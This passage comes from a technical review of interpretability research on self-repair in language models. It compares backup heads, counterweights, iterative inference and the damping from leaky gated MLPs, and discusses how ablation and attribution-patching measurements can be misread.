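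They then removed this circuit and ran the same search on the connections that remained. In a separate test, they removed only the circuit's 20 most important connections. The table shows the largest share of the difference that any newly found circuit restored.

| Model | Whole circuit removed | Top 20 connections removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02% | 3.3% |
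| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.003% | 1.6% |

The model doesn't have a second compact circuit ready for every task. Punzo and colleagues caution that their search could miss a backup spread over many connections, or one that appears only with other prompts or another measure of success.

The search could also miss backups that use the same inputs as the circuit. In all four models, the first MLP layer was among the most important components, and its connection to the input had one of the highest scores. Removing that connection would deprive any later backup of information it may need. The same would happen in the task with Mary and John if a researcher removed both the name movers and the heads that detect the repeated name, because the backups also need the information that "John" is repeated. A closer comparison would remove only the last components that write the answer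 and measure which others contribute more.

### What automated searches can miss

Researchers increasingly use algorithms to find circuits, because large models have too many components to test by hand. When a model has backups, the result depends on when the algorithm discards parts. In the example max(a, b), an algorithm that tests each part in the intact model and then discards every part that seems unnecessary would discard both and lose the output. An algorithm that discards each part as soon as a test shows no harm would discard the first part it tests and keep the second. The resulting circuit would work, but whether it kept a or b would be arbitrary.

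Speed adds another source of error. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion neuron activations, each of which would need its own run. Attribution patching (AtP) instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

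This assumes that the output changes along a straight line. The assumption is especially risky when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers, as happens under strong compensation. Suppose corrupting a head changes the output by −1 directly and by +0.9 through later layers, for a total of −0.1. If the method overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is −1 + 0.99 = −0.01, a tenth of the true total.

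The improved method, AtP*, reduces this problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. If a later layer causes the cancellation, blocking it exposes the head's direct effect. AtP* then averages the absolute values of the estimates so that positive and negative ones can't cancel. In one of the worst misses it corrected, the direct effect was 12.2 times the total effect.

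AtP* is therefore better at finding a head whose loss the model compensates for, but not at finding the dormant head that would compensate. Blocking gradients doesn't remove anything from the forward pass, so a dormant backup still has a gradient near zero. This helps explain why AtP* reached an AUC of only 0.665 in the test on GPT-2 small, even though it was the best gradient-based score on the intact model.

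Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the highest-ranked components with real patching. This removes false positives, but each check still measures only the net effect after compensation. They also propose patching random groups of the remaining components to estimate how much the ranking missed, which can reveal some interactions that patching one component at a time can't. But if the name movers have already been identified as important and left out of these groups, they stay active during the test, and their backups may still appear unnecessary.

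A second search after removing the components found in the first would address this more directly. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* calculated AtP* scores before and after removing the name movers and ranked heads by the difference, the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938, almost the same as with full ablations. In GPT-2 small, this takes about 24 backward passes, compared with 283 forward runs for conditional co-ablation. However, the second search depends on the first finding the name movers, even though their backups hide much of their importance.

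## Do later components react to damage, or stop opposing a signal that has gone?

A later component can contribute more to a logit after an ablation without taking over the ablated component's function. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later one, which reads the early one's output, adds −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. If zero-ablating the early component also brings the later one's output to zero, the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the early component's direct effect was x. The compensatory effect is 0.7x, but it arises only because the later component has nothing left to cancel.

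Rushing and Nanda call this erasure only if the second component depends on the first. If a third, earlier component drives both instead, ablating the component that adds x leaves the second component's −0.7x in place, and the logit falls by the full x. So a component that lowers the answer logit compensates for an ablation only if the ablation weakens the signal that causes it to do so.

### Heads and neurons that lower the answer

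The best-known case is the task with Mary and John, where the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, make the correct name less likely. According to Ahmad and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues showed in 2023 that L10H7 suppresses whatever token the model is predicting, a behaviour called copy suppression. Ablating the name movers makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 has less to suppress.

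MLP neurons can do the same. Rushing and Nanda ablated head L10H11 in Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most. For each token, they looked at the neuron in that layer whose contribution had risen the most. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. The layer as a whole was nearly always raising that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden the neuron's reduced opposition.

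A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where the last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that repaired the most made up for 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8 in over 40% of instances. The neuron that repairs the most isn't always the same one. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the repairing neurons may be suppression neurons, each of which lowers the probability of its own small group of related tokens.

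Their method also selects the largest changes after the fact, and some neuron will always have changed the most. They suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly and mostly cancel each other. The contributions of the strongest neurons can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

More recent work has found suppression in the last layers of other models. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. A simple classifier could usually read the correct count from the models' internal vectors, but the models' answers were not much better than chance. On about 100 prompts that Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, the last attention layer widened the gap in probability between the chosen count and the correct one by about 9 percentage points, and the last MLP layer by about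 8. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the last MLP layer produced almost all of the effect, widening the gap by about 7.5 points.

These figures don't show how strongly the layers oppose the correct answer. The prompts were chosen because the model got them wrong, so the wrong count has to come out ahead, and a layer can widen the gap just by promoting the wrong count. In a separate, more direct experiment, Datta and colleagues copied the output of one late head in Qwen2.5-3B from a clean run into a corrupted one, and the model's preference for the correct count fell. They found suppression, but they didn't test for anti-erasure by ablating an earlier component to see whether the opposition weakened.

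### Measuring how much of a signal is missing

An ordinary ablation compares two states, one with a component intact and one with it replaced. A later component that switches on when the signal from the ablated component disappears can change by the same amount as one that always responds in proportion to that signal. Telling them apart requires varying the signal in steps.

Ahmad and colleagues did this in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models judged whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, such as which sport an athlete plays. The statements come from a collection of 1,209 records, so these are probably the same facts that McGrath and colleagues used, though without the extra words that can give an answer away. The score was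 the average logit of the correct verdict's spellings, such as "True" and "true", minus the average logit of the wrong verdict's spellings. They analyzed only pairs for which the model judged both statements correctly, between 478 and 598 per model.

Ahmad and colleagues searched each model's weights for units whose output strongly raises or lowers words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong". Most of these units were MLP neurons, and the others were single output directions of attention heads or MLP layers. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, supported the correct verdict and carried much of the signal. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner statement reduced the score by 53% to 57%. This drop overstates the core's contribution, because the swap inserts the opposite signal as well as removing the original. If the score changes linearly with the signal,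 removing the signal alone would lower the score by about half as much.

The dose, λ, measures how much of the original signal is left. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. If a researcher sets the neuron to the value v, then

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is +1 if the neuron keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint, where its value supports neither verdict, and −1 at the partner's value. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. On the true statement, setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, but setting it to zero gives 2(4 − 0)/(−2) = −4. A researcher who set it to zero to delete the signal would instead insert the opposite signal at four times the strength. Every zero, mean or resample ablation corresponds to a dose that depends on the data.

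### The nested intervention and the straight line

To measure a later unit r at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues combine two interventions:

1. Set the core to dose λ on the original statement, and record the score.
2. Set the core to the same dose on the partner statement, measured from the partner's point of view, and store r's activation.
3. Return to the original statement with the core still at dose λ, insert the stored activation at r, and record the score again.

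The first score minus the second is E(λ), r's contribution at that dose. If E is positive, r supports the correct verdict, and if it is negative, r opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they find that this contribution approximately follows a line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

At a dose of 0, the core has the same value on both statements, so r gets no information from it about which statement is the input. Anything r still contributes must come from other sources, and the first term, own, measures this contribution. The second term measures how r responds to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call r a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning r opposes the signal, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning r passes the signal on.

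Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5. In the intact model, r contributes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. At a dose of 0, the opposing term is gone and r contributes +0.2. The unit adds the same 0.2 in both states, but a researcher who compared only the totals would see the contribution change from negative to positive and might wrongly conclude that a backup had switched on.

The next table applies the line to this example and to five real units, using the fitted values for own and γ. L27.n13033 is neuron 13033 in layer 27, counting layers from 0.

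| Unit | own | γ | E in the intact model | E at dose 0 | E at dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen, L27.n13033 | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Gemma, L38.n7088 | −0.195 | −0.653 | −0.85 | −0.20 | 0.46 |
| Llama, a direction in head L22H1 | 0.003 | −0.007 | −0.004 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Mistral, L24.n4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
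| Qwen, L24.n8308 (relay) | 0.171 | 0.086 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

When the core's signal is gone, the strongest counterweights still oppose the correct verdict because they also receive opposing signals from elsewhere. They compensate by opposing it less, as the MLP layers in the Chinchilla model did. The direction in Llama's head L22H1 does change sign, as in the invented example, but its effect is tiny.

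The Mistral neuron matters most for the dispute. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 after the signal is removed, as expected of a dormant backup. According to the fitted line, however, its contribution in the intact model is near zero only because two opposing contributions of nearly equal size cancel.

### How strong is the evidence for the line?

Of the 81 units that come after a core neuron and can respond to it, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues describe the 68 as following the law, but this test only checks that the contribution changes with the dose, not that the change is linear.

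The three doses used for fitting, +1, 0 and −1, are a weak test of straightness. Suppose r's activation is some function f of the core's activation plus a part that comes from elsewhere, and that the score depends linearly on r's activation. If g is the effect of one unit of that activation on the score, then

E(λ) = own + g·[f(m − λΔ/2) − f(m + λΔ/2)]

Reversing the sign of λ reverses the sign of the second term, so the points at +1, 0 and −1 lie on a straight line for any f, even a switch.

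The doses in between, at +½ and −½, are more informative. If a unit switched abruptly at exactly the midpoint, its response at these doses would miss the line by a quarter of its total range. The median error at these held-out doses was only 9%, which counts against such a sharp switch for a typical unit. A gentle curve remains possible. Ahmad and colleagues report that a quadratic curve through the fitted points predicted the held-out ones better, with about a sixth of the line's weighted squared error. One strong counterweight in Mistral, L31.n13669, didn't follow its line at all at the held-out doses.

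These are also averages over hundreds of statements. If a unit switched on abruptly for each statement, but at doses spread evenly from +1 to −1 across statements, its average response would be a straight line. Dose curves for single statements would show whether this happens.

There is better evidence that the opposition is part of the trained model and not a product of the experiment. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction that the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later unit reads from it. Units whose reading directions aligned better with the core's output tended to have a larger γ in magnitude, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Alignment is computed from the weights alone, without ablation. However, it can't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates with the size of a unit's ordinary contribution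 about as well as with the size of γ.

The strongest counterweights also responded to the core in the base models, before instruction tuning. At doses below −1, most responses level off, so Ahmad and colleagues limit the law to doses between −1 and +1.

Their main experiments cover one task and one position in the text, the token where the model outputs its verdict. They also chose units whose output corresponds to readable words about truth, which would have excluded any backup whose output doesn't. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about models in general.

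### The same test on the backup heads of GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on components chosen by other researchers, using the task with Mary and John. They treated two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core and swapped the two names to make each pair of prompts. Ten heads in the known circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them fit the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers and the name mover L10H0.

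L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. The slopes of the five backups ranged from −0.018 to −0.127 and added up to −0.31. So the line fits the backups, but most of the standing opposition in this circuit comes from one head that nobody had described as a backup.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* found a much larger role for the backups, which together gained 1.11 logits when it set the name movers to zero. The two experiments used different interventions and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Part of the difference may come from zero ablation inserting an opposite signal, or from responses that the line doesn't describe.

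The results agree better on which backups respond. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the name movers strongly changed the effects of L10H2 and L11H2 but barely changed those of L10H1 and L10H10. L11H2 and L10H2 also have the steepest slopes of the backups, while L10H10's slope is very small and L10H1's is indistinguishable from zero.

L11H10, the other negative name mover, was the exception, as its contribution first fell and then rose as the dose decreased. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 together with the two name movers, L11H10's response became nearly linear and almost four times as steep. L11H10 evidently received much of the signal through L10H7, which was changing at the same time. A curved response can therefore come from a chain of simple responses as well as from a switch.

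### What would tell a backup from a counterweight?

Three explanations could account for a component that contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is gone. The table shows what each predicts at other doses. The backups in the table get information about the answer by another route, and they reduce their output whenever an earlier component has written an answer, right or wrong.

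| Explanation | Dose +2 | +1 (intact) | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Backup that responds gradually | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Backup that responds only when the signal is nearly gone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing a signal in steps from its normal strength (+1) to nothing (0) can rule out an abrupt backup, but it can't distinguish a gradual backup from a counterweight, because both respond the same way over that range. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduced the name movers' outputs in steps and found that the backups became steadily more important, which fits both explanations.

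The two explanations predict different results when the researcher inserts the opposite signal. A counterweight should support the original answer even more, because it now opposes the wrong one. A backup of the kind in the table should become inactive again, because an answer has been written, even though it is the wrong one. In many of the units that Ahmad and colleagues measured, support for the original answer kept rising as the dose went from 0 to −1, as expected of a counterweight.

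Their test for a slope would miss a backup that behaves as in the second or third row. Such a backup contributes the same amount at +1 and −1, so its fitted slope is zero and it looks like a unit that doesn't respond to the core. Seven of the 81 units had slopes indistinguishable from zero. They may be unconnected to the core, but we can't tell from the slope alone. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component could have almost no connection to the core's signal in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. They call this "genuine gating" and say that their work doesn't rule it out.

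Strengthening the signal would be another useful test. At a dose of +2, a counterweight should oppose the answer more than usual, while a backup that is already idle should not change. Ahmad and colleagues did not use doses above +1, but Rushing and Nanda did something similar with single heads. They added three times the output of head L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium to the stream that head reads. The head's direct effect fell, and in further runs it fell in proportion to the amount added. Nothing was missing, so the head can't have been reacting to damage. Other heads responded by contributing more, so this isn't a general rule.

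Both accounts can be true of one ablation. Gupta and colleagues measured a release of suppression by one group of heads and a separate response from the rest of the model. Both can even be true of a single head. Rushing and Nanda observed that backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text. When they gave these heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups also began to copy names in the task with Mary and John. The backups evidently have the ability and the information to copy names, but something written to the stream between the name movers and the backups suppresses the copying. One can describe such a head as a backup that responds to damage or as a name copier that is normally suppressed. If its contribution follows the same line at every dose, the two descriptions make the same predictions and differ only in wording.

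Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair in general is the release of a connection that was already active. Their results support this for many units in one kind of task and for part of one circuit in GPT-2 small, but do not show that it explains most of the compensation when a researcher ablates a whole layer.

### What standing opposition would mean at each depth

If later layers cancel a fixed share of what an earlier layer contributes to the answer, compensation will be proportional to the direct effect. This would explain why the line for layer 23 of the Chinchilla model fits so well, and why nearly all of the response there came from MLP layers that had been opposing the answer. Backup components could also produce a close fit, but only if the amount they restored happened to match the loss on each prompt.

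The simplest version also predicts how the slope should change with depth. Suppose that each later MLP layer cancels 11% of whatever remains of an attention layer's contribution. After n such layers, the cancelled share is

1 − 0.89ⁿ

A fixed share for every MLP layer gives 69% for attention layer 23, which has ten MLP layers after it, 44% for attention layer 28, which has five, and 21% for attention layer 31, which has two. The slope would fall steadily towards the end of the model, but the points would still lie close to the line. Since the fit also became poor in the last few layers, a fixed share can't be the whole explanation.

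The strongest counterweights in Qwen and Mistral were in the last layer, and the strongest one in Gemma was in layer 38 (the last is 41). If nearly all of the opposition in the Chinchilla model came from its last MLP layer, even the last attention layer should show strong compensation, because that MLP layer comes after it. McGrath and colleagues found the reverse. Either much of the opposition in that model comes earlier, or its last MLP layers don't respond to the output of the last attention layers. Results from the other models can't settle this, because choosing units by the words they promote or suppress favours late layers.

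The two accounts also imply different interpretations of an ablation result. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit, but ablating the layer lowers that logit by only 0.3. If later layers were already cancelling 0.7 in the intact model, the layer's net contribution was 0.3, and the ablation measured it correctly. If a backup supplied the 0.7 only after the ablation, the layer was contributing the full 1, and the ablation underestimated its contribution by 0.7.

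The distinction matters for the Chinchilla model, where the response shifted from attention layers to MLP layers with depth. If the attention layers mostly act as backups and the MLP layers mostly stop opposing the lost signal, ablation would underestimate a layer's importance more at layer 18 than at layer 23, even if the restored share were the same. But attention layer 20's rise after the loss of layer 18 could also be a drop in opposition. Doubling layer 18's output would help distinguish the two explanations. If layer 20 is an inactive backup, it would not change, but if it opposes layer 18's signal, it would start to push the answer down.

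## Why would training produce layers that counteract one another?

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions while all of its components are working, so the ability to replace a missing layer does not help. McGrath and colleagues therefore found the Hydra effect surprising and wrote that it looks like a waste of parameters.

Ordinary use can still damage a model, for example through quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Gupta and colleagues quantized the main name-retrieving heads of Pythia-410M to 4 bits, with deliberately poor settings. When they quantized ten heads, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 0.54. Compensation can therefore be useful in practice. But this damage came after training, so it can't explain why training produced the ability to compensate.

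### Damage during training

Compensation between layers can't require training with dropout, since the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still compensates. Dropout would encourage compensation, though, because it trains a model to work with parts missing.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may cause similar damage by accident. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, a model with backups loses less performance while that component recovers. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. It would require breakages frequent enough for training to strengthen the backups, which nobody has shown. One could test whether components whose direct effect suddenly collapses during training end up with stronger backups, but the public Pythia checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so they would miss short breakages.

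McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition but don't develop the idea. In superposition, a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. Their directions overlap, so writing one feature also adds a little of others. One possibility is that later layers learn to subtract the excess, and would subtract less after an ablation.

### Redundancy in the text

Rohweder and colleagues look for the cause in the training data. In a recipe, for example, the ingredients and the instructions may both be evidence that the dish is a dessert. The researchers prove that when such pieces of evidence depend only on a shared hidden variable, each adds its own term to the variable's log-probability. If training leads different components to use different pieces, ablating one component still leaves the model with some of the evidence.

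Their last theorem states that ablating one of these components doesn't lower the average support for the correct token at all. It assumes diminishing returns, where each further piece of evidence adds less than the one before. Diminishing returns alone make the drop in support smaller but don't remove it. For example, if support is log(1 + s) and two components each add 1 to s, ablating one lowers support from 1.10 to 0.69. The theorem's conclusion must therefore depend on something more, and it doesn't match the Chinchilla model, where later layers usually restored only part of the lost support.

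Rohweder and colleagues also trained small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequences with the same surface statistics. They report a stronger Hydra effect when distant parts of a sequence shared a hidden variable, so the training data may affect how much layers compensate. Redundancy in the text explains where the spare information comes from, but not why a later component uses more of it when an earlier one is missing.

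### Each layer may correct a draft

According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Balef and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2017 and 2018 on networks with skip connections. Rushing and Nanda apply it to self-repair. For example, an early component might write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so and writes a signal that the task is done. If that head is ablated, the original signal stays in the stream, and a later head can copy the name instead.

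The ability to compensate would be useful even without ablations. In ordinary text, an early head sometimes misses a name or copies it only weakly, and a later head that detects and corrects this improves the prediction. The later head would respond to an ablation in the same way, without any special mechanism for damage.

A simple version makes the prediction precise. Let t be the ideal answer logit and gₗ the draft after layer l. Each layer adds a fixed share α of the remaining error:

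gₗ = gₗ₋₁ + α(t − gₗ₋₁)

If an ablation removes a contribution c, the next layer adds αc more than usual. The layer after that finds an extra error of (1 − α)c and adds α of that. After n later layers,

share restored = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

The same formula described MLP layers that each cancel a fixed share of an earlier contribution, because the correction α(t − gₗ₋₁) equals αt − αgₗ₋₁. The first term supports the answer, while the second opposes whatever is already in the stream. A layer that finishes a draft is therefore a counterweight in the sense of Ahmad and colleagues, and the two accounts can describe the same computation. They can still differ in the sign of a layer's ordinary contribution. In this simple version, every layer raises the answer logit as long as the draft is below t. The MLP layers that lowered the logit in the Chinchilla model would fit only if earlier layers had pushed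 the draft above t.

Early layers mostly prepare information for later ones, so the formula can apply only once the model has begun to form an answer, around the middle of its depth. From there, the restored share should fall steadily towards the last layer. The table uses α = 0.11, which gives 69% when ten layers follow. It also uses the layer 23 variances from the earlier worked example, which are 1 for the direct effects and 0.041 for the errors.

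| Later correcting layers | Share restored | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.92 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 11% | 0.23 |

R² falls as well because the response shrinks while the errors stay the same size. This resembles the last few layers of the Chinchilla model. The formula fits earlier layers less well. It predicts a larger restored share than the 70% estimated for the middle layers, and an R² that keeps rising towards earlier layers, whereas the measured R² peaks at layer 23. A narrower range of direct effects in those layers could lower R², but it wouldn't lower the restored share.

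### Evidence for and against iterative inference

When Rushing and Nanda fed attention heads their own output, some heads contributed less and others contributed more. The decreases fit the hypothesis if that output signals that the task is done, but the increases don't. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are better evidence for the hypothesis, because they can do the same job as earlier heads.

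If layers refine a draft, running some of them again might refine it further. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeatedly applied a block of layers in existing models without retraining them, and reported results consistent with this view. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) trained models whose layers could repeat their computation. Later layers consistently used more repetitions than early ones, which is consistent with models refining their answers mainly in the second half of their layers. However, these models learned to repeat layers during training, so ordinary transformers may divide computation between early and late layers differently.

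Balef and colleagues also list self-repair as support for iterative inference. Using it as evidence here would be circular, because the hypothesis is meant to explain self-repair.

Some heads don't fit the hypothesis. Self-repair doesn't seem to occur for previous-token heads, and perhaps not for induction heads. Rushing and Nanda also cite the heads in GPT-2 small that steer attention away from the repeated name. These heads are part of a multi-step circuit that a model can't easily repeat at many depths, so some tasks may be too complex for several layers to attempt in turn.

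### Neighbouring layers cancel part of each other's output

In five of the seven model families that Patrawala and colleagues studied, neighbouring layers undid each other's work, which refining a draft doesn't require. Their outputs had an average cosine of about −0.2, measured on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and the opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Some pairs reached −0.4, while layers further apart usually had a cosine near zero or positive.

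Unrelated vectors are almost exactly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a cosine of −0.2 is large in magnitude. For random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, which puts even −0.1 about six standard deviations below zero. Patrawala and colleagues also compared the measurements with outputs drawn independently from the two layers' real outputs, to allow for directions that a layer favours. A typical case of cancellation was still about three standard deviations from the value expected from this comparison.

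The opposition is learned. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, appeared between some middle layers by 21%, and then grew stronger and spread. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output in the next layer's input, the opposition changed almost linearly with the scale. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as what was missing, most clearly in early layers. This looks like compensation for an ablation, although the cosine doesn't measure the effect on the answer.

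They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. At the last part of the number "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might use the context to keep only "million". Two observations fit this idea. Cancellation occurred more often on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context. It also seemed selective, since the next layer almost completely reversed some of the main directions in the earlier layer's output and reinforced others. But they did not test whether the reversed directions correspond to wrong features.

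### How closed gates cancel what they read

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, argue that most of this cancellation has a simpler cause. Many current models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron computes two numbers from the normalised stream. One number, t, controls a gate, and the other, s, is the signal that passes through it. The neuron then adds φ(t)·s·d to the stream, where d is its output vector and φ is often the SiLU function:

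φ(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The gate is closed when t is zero or negative. SiLU is slightly negative for negative t, with a minimum of −0.278, so a closed gate can still pass a small signal with its sign reversed. If t = 2 and s = 2, the neuron adds about 3.5 times d. If t = −1 and s = 2, it subtracts about 0.54 times d. When d points roughly along the direction that the neuron reads, an open gate strengthens that direction and a closed gate weakens it.

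Each such neuron has little effect, but there are many of them. In the middle layers of the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, 53% to 91% of neurons had output vectors pointing at least slightly along the direction they read, and 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. Together, the closed neurons make the MLP layer partly cancel its input. Averaged over directions, an MLP layer cancelled 15% to 46% of a vector in its input, although it amplified a fifth to a third of individual directions.

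To measure how much this contributes to cancellation, they removed the previous layer's output v from the next MLP layer's input only. They measured everything along v, in units of its length:

next layer's output along v = A + C − D

The attention layer writes an amount A along v. The MLP layer writes C along v when v is missing from its input and C − D when v is present, where D is the damping. Neighbouring layers cancel when D is larger than A + C. In the ten gated models, neurons with closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of D. This share can exceed 100% because neurons with open gates can contribute to D with the opposite sign.

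In all ten models, the next MLP layer opposed the previous layer's output from another token slightly more strongly than that layer's output at the current token, so the damping wasn't specific to what the previous layer had just written. The pattern of reversed and reinforced directions also appeared with another token's output, so it doesn't show that a layer rejects features selectively. The concentration of damping in neighbouring layers can also be explained without special targeting. An MLP layer two steps later damped the original output at 90% to 95% of the next layer's rate, but the layer in between had already removed part of that output and attention had added some back.

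Dam and Gopalakrishnan then removed the negative part of the gate function while continuing to train two models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average cosine between neighbouring outputs rose from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with the usual function. In Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from −0.222 to +0.148, compared with −0.181. This is strong evidence that the leak causes the cancellation in these models. Both became worse at predicting text, by 0.165 and 0.341 nats per token, but they had little time to adapt. Small models trained from scratch without the negative part had about the same loss as ordinary ones, so it is unclear whether the leak is useful or just a side effect of a common activation function.

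The cancellation still depends on training, which sets the neuron weights that produce it. In OLMo-1B, D grew from 0.004 to 0.304 over training while C changed little. The cosine became negative somewhere between 33 and 64 billion tokens into training.

### Is this the compensation measured on the answer logit?

The two effects overlap by definition. If v is removed from an MLP layer's input, the layer writes D more along v than it does in the intact model, which partly replaces what the ablation removed. If v raises the answer logit, part of this replacement can raise it too. The layer already counteracts v in the intact model, so no component has to detect the ablation.

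The two measurements can still peak at different depths, because the cosine compares whole vectors, while the direct effect counts only the part along the answer direction. Suppose an early layer and a later layer each write a vector of length 10, and the layer after each one cancels 20% of that vector in every direction. If the early layer's vector has a length of 0.1 along the answer direction and the later layer's has a length of 5, the cancellation along that direction is 0.02 for the early layer and 1 for the later one. The cosine would be the same in both cases, but the cancellation's effect on the answer logit would be fifty times as large for the later layer.

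Late layers may also add support for the same token while damping each other's output. A larger A + C can then make the cosine positive even if D is unchanged. GPT-2 is an example. Patrawala and colleagues found no cancellation in it and suggested dropout might be the reason. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that its MLP layers do damp the previous layer's output, and that the model writes more along that output in other ways. So the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found in GPT-2 could still depend partly on damping.

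But the gate leak can't be the general explanation, because GPT-2 has no gated neurons. Its damping comes from active neurons whose output vectors oppose what they read. McGrath and colleagues describe the MLP layers of their Chinchilla model as two-layer perceptrons, which suggests that they have no gates either. Those layers might damp their input as GPT-2's do, but nobody has measured this.

The average strength of damping is also weak evidence about damping along the answer direction. If ten later MLP layers each cancelled 15% of a contribution, together they would cancel 80%, and at 46% each they would cancel almost all of it. Both totals exceed the roughly 70% estimated for the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, but the per-layer rates come mainly from the first five eighths of each model and vary widely between directions. Copy-suppression heads, which target the token the model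 is predicting, must also work differently from a leak that weakens most of what an MLP layer reads.

Comparing Llama-2-7B with ReluLLaMA-7B would help separate the two effects. ReluLLaMA-7B is a version of Llama-2-7B with a gate function that is never negative, and it keeps only 11% of the average damping. If both models compensated equally for ablated layers, the leak would contribute little to compensation. If ReluLLaMA-7B compensated much less, the leak would be a likely cause, although further training also changed the model in other ways.

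### When suppression appears during training

Some opposition is clearly useful. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed the task with Mary and John through the training of Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Early on, all three models preferred the repeated name, "John", for a period. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M gave the correct name the higher logit on only 31.7% of prompts, even though its predictions on general text kept improving.

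In Pythia-160M, 21 heads weakened the preference for the correct name at that point. Replacing their outputs with an average from prompts without a repeated name improved the difference between the correct and the repeated name by 0.80 logits. Changing only the name that these heads read at the first mention made their contribution follow the new name, so the heads were copying the wrong name.

In the fully trained model, head L8H9 does the most to correct this. It attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. The table shows how the head developed. A negative projection means the head's output points against the repeated name.

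| Training step | Attention to the second mention | Projection onto the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 85% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 93% | −6.22 |

To test whether this change alone could help, Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the model from step 2,000. The logit difference between the two names rose from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the way to its final value. The same swap closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. Learning to suppress the repeated name therefore explains a substantial part of the recovery.

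Training may produce layers that counteract one another because copying helps on many prompts but gives wrong answers on others, and a suppressing head can correct those mistakes. This reason has nothing to do with ablation. However, L8H9 suppresses a wrong answer, while the best-known suppressing head in GPT-2 small suppresses the correct one. A head that reduces overconfident copying might help on average and still suppress some correct answers, but the Pythia experiments don't test this.

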